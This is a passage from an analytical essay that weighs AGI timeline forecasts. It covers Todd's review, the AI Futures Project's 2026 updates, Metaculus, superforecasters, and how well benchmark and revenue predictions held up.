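Eli Lifland, who contributed to Samotsvety's 2023 forecast, has since published forecasts with a different group, the AI Futures Project. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers thought the team considered AGI more likely than not by 2027. The team later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Epoch AI noted that Lifland's own median for AGI was at one point around 2031.

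Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By July they had raised that to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, their forecasts moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

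The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

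They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

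They then projected the trend forward in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent improvement in "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments, gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending AI companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gave mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on the recent pace being real and continuing. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a pace near the bottom of that range would have been much less at odds with the model. The team also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

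The November forecast can't be added to Samotsvety's row in Todd's table as an update, because only Lifland connects the two groups and an AI that excels at AI research might still be poor at much other intellectual work. The team also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI is closer to AGI in Todd's sense, though harder to reach.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but thought the team had gone too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that much of the sudden change in opinion came from people catching up on evidence they should have taken seriously months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going.

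## How Todd weighed the groups, and how their forecasts fared

In his review for 80,000 Hours, Todd wrote that he put "some weight on all the groups" and concluded that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. He used no formula to combine the five groups' forecasts and didn't give his weights, so readers can't work out how his conclusion would change if, for example, he trusted the superforecasters twice as much.

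In his table of strengths and weaknesses, Todd considers what each group knows about AI, how skilled it is at forecasting, whether it attracts people who already expect early AGI, whether it gains from hype, and how old its forecast is. Company leaders and researchers understand the technology but have no proven skill in forecasting. The three groups of forecasters have shown that skill on near-term events, but Todd doubts that it carries over to something as distant and unfamiliar as AGI.

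Numerical weights would probably not have improved Todd's judgement of the groups, and would have made it look more exact than it was. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that cites Todd's review, that there is no empirical basis for weighting knowledge of AI against skill in forecasting.

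Todd thinks leaders have been too optimistic and that Metaculus and Samotsvety attract people who are keen on AI, which are reasons to move those three dates later. He also thinks researchers and the 2022 superforecasters have already proved too pessimistic about some things, which is a reason to move their dates earlier. Together, these corrections would bring the earliest and latest dates in his table closer together.

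### Averaging the dates

Todd didn't calculate a simple average of the forecasts, but one shows how much the weights matter. The five 25% dates are 2026, 2027, 2029, 2032 and 2047, with a mean of about 2032 and a median of 2029. Dropping the superforecasters' 2047, which comes from an old forecast, lowers the mean by almost four years, to about 2028.5, but the median by only one, to 2028.

Neither figure is a real combined forecast, because the groups were forecasting different things. Averaging dates also gives a different answer from averaging probabilities. Four of the groups published enough figures for a rough estimate of their chance of AGI by 2030: about 44% for Metaculus, around 30% for Samotsvety, 19% for the researchers and perhaps 2% for the superforecasters. The average is a little under 25%, so it reaches 25% in about 2030 or 2031. The mean of the dates when each group reaches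 25% is almost 2034. Most of the difference comes from the superforecasters, because one very late date can add many years to an average of dates, while one near-zero probability among four can pull the average at most a quarter below that of the other three.

### Whether the groups were converging

Todd claims only that the groups moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues go further and write that the range of estimates has narrowed.

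Between 2022 and 2026, all the groups' forecasts seem to have moved about ten years or more earlier, without the others getting much closer to Metaculus. In 2022, the Metaculus median was 2040, while the AI Impacts researchers and the XPT superforecasters both had medians of 2060. By late 2026, the Metaculus median was about 2030, and earlier that year LEAP had produced medians of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The gap between Metaculus and the others was 20 years in 2022 and 17 to 20 years in 2026, though the comparison is rough because the definitions changed in between. Only superforecasters and experts clearly moved closer to each other.

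Some of the 21-year span in Todd's table comes from the age of the older forecasts. The Metaculus median moved nine years earlier between October 2022 and December 2024. If the superforecasters' 25% date had moved by the same amount, it would have been 2038, and the table would have spanned 12 years. The age of the forecasts could therefore explain nearly half of the span. This is a guess, because nobody asked the superforecasters again in time for the review.

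The groups' shared shift to earlier dates is also weaker evidence than five independent changes of mind would be. Language models surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023, according to a post that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped draft. Groups that changed their dates afterwards were largely reacting to the same news. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes. They still rate the shift as a highly robust signal, citing the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus and Todd's review. But Todd's review draws on the other two, so the three are not independent evidence.

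### The aeroplane argument

Todd argues that people shouldn't ignore AGI just because experts disagree about it. If 30% of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, he writes, you should act as if there were a significant risk rather than do nothing because there was no consensus.

The reasoning is sound for precautions that require little sacrifice. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is greater than the sacrifice divided by the loss the precaution would prevent. For example, spending $1 to prevent a $100 loss is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A passenger who gets off the plane loses a few hours and may save their life, so it hardly matters whether the risk is 5% or 30%.

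For the same reason, the argument doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. It is equally strong whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is small or large, and it gives no reason to believe one group's date over another's.

Preparing for AGI is also a harder choice than getting off a plane, because some precautions are expensive. Sarma and colleagues argue that early spending on technical staff and on ways to test AI systems would be useful even if transformative AI took until 2050. But they warn that premature regulation could favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending. They recommend starting with measures that are worth having whenever AGI arrives. Decision-makers still need an estimate of the date to judge expensive measures that make sense only if AGI is close.

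### Objections from readers

Todd's longer article began with the views of company leaders, and several readers objected when he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as "The case for AGI by 2030". One commenter thought competition for investment almost forced AI executives to give early dates, and compared them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco. Another pointed out that researchers and superforecasters had given much later dates in surveys, including 2116 for the automation of all jobs.

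Todd replied that the superforecasters' dates were weak evidence because they came from 2022, before ChatGPT and reasoning models. He also said he was critical of the leaders' forecasts and that his argument didn't depend on them. One critic then asked why he had quoted Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at all, and accused him of playing expert opinion up or down as it suited him. That complaint is fair to the article's opening but less fair to the review, which lists the leaders' incentives and past over-optimism next to their date.

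Readers also disagreed about whether Amodei kept postponing his prediction. A commenter noted that he had said two to three years in 2023 and was still saying much the same 20 months later. One reply was that Amodei had been describing different things. In 2023 he meant an AI that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and later he meant a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These are clearly different, though someone added in a further reply that Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past. *2025 in ai predictions*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, judges Amodei "probably wrong" on one of his forecasts for that year, though perhaps not by much.

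In the same discussion, a commenter argued that the companies' revenue forecasts were too low for a world with AGI. OpenAI forecast about $100–120 billion for 2029, and Anthropic forecast $34.5 billion for 2027. Todd suggested that OpenAI had kept its figure low because investors wouldn't believe a higher one. The commenter asked whether OpenAI was therefore telling the truth about AGI and lying about money. Todd later reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, nearly twice the figure the commenter had quoted for 2027. Whatever the reason for the companies' low forecasts, they were poor evidence that progress would be slow.

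### Todd's preferred method

Todd prefers to work "bottom up", from the causes of AI progress rather than from other people's forecasts. In *The case for and against AGI by 2030*, the podcast version of his longer article, he names four main causes: companies train larger base models, teach them to reason, give them more time to think about each problem, and build "scaffolding", software that helps them carry out multi-step tasks. He estimates how long each can continue and what AI could do if they all did. Readers can check these steps, but not an executive's hunch. However, extrapolating trends can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and someone still has to judge whether the resulting systems would count as AGI. Company leaders also study the same trends, so Todd's method isn't an independent check on their forecasts.

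### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected within six months had typically taken six to 18 months.

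Many of his examples come from LEAP. They include FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. He also used METR's measure of task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time.

| Measure, for the end of 2026 | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
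|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | about 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He counts three of his LEAP forecasts as within the range he gave and two as far too slow. He predicted that the leading companies' combined revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may have been too optimistic. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point.

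He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the first score. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 32%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

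The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less reliable than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 hard problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. That score meant solving five problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. Solving a few more problems could therefore change the score a lot. Even so, a forecast of 14% for the following year was clearly too low.

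Forecasts of task length went out of date even faster. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That was just short of the panel's typical forecast for December.

That survey doesn't fit Todd's ranking. On one question, superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI beating a benchmark of human forecasting skill, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In late 2025, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts usually gave similar forecasts and that, when they differed, experts tended to expect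 more progress. The XPT superforecasters had also forecast AI test results less accurately than experts. Todd's ranking is therefore plausible for the period as a whole, but the difference between superforecasters and experts was often small.

Todd sat on the panel and chose which questions to write about, so his scoring is not independent. He was open about his own errors, but he didn't apply one scoring rule to every question that had an answer. As with the XPT results, several of his examples measure the same underlying progress.

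### Forecasts for 2025

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI doesn't fit the forecasts that Epoch AI studied. These came from the mostly junior, AI-focused group described earlier, whose 421 members answered a survey by the AI Digest, a site about AI progress, around the start of 2025.

| Measure, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
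| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. The clearest miss was on revenue, where the forecast was too low. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

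This group expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd's LEAP forecast was 32% by the end of 2026. Disagreement about the starting point may have contributed to the gap. OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured closer to 19% in its own tests.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, but she soon doubted her forecast for 2026. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

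Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the AI tests, but a gap at least that large would appear about 39% of the time by chance if both groups were equally good. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the later group still had fairly short timelines, so the result is weak evidence about how well people who expect AGI in 2060 forecast.

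### From test scores to AGI dates

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, and the record of older predictions isn't encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts' or from those in predictions that had already failed. Forecasts of test scores are easier to check, but people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who differ over how much test scores show about progress towards AGI. Rapid progress on tests gives people who expected AI to stall a good reason to change their minds, but it gives Erdil much less reason to change his.

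Some evidence supports Erdil's kind of doubt. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of task length, including one that Todd had posted, with OpenAI's and Google's data on how they use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the dates by around three years rather than decades, since closing it takes about five doublings and METR measured one doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

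Past errors don't provide a simple way to correct the forecasts either. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. But in the 2025 survey, revenue was among the things people underestimated most.

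Even Todd's finding about company leaders is consistent with very different dates for AGI. Todd says that in January 2025 they expected it in two to five years. If those forecasts run up to a year late, as their six-month forecasts did, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2031. But a six-month forecast that runs a year late has also taken three times as long as expected. If AGI takes up to three times as long as the leaders expect, the range would be 2027 to 2040.
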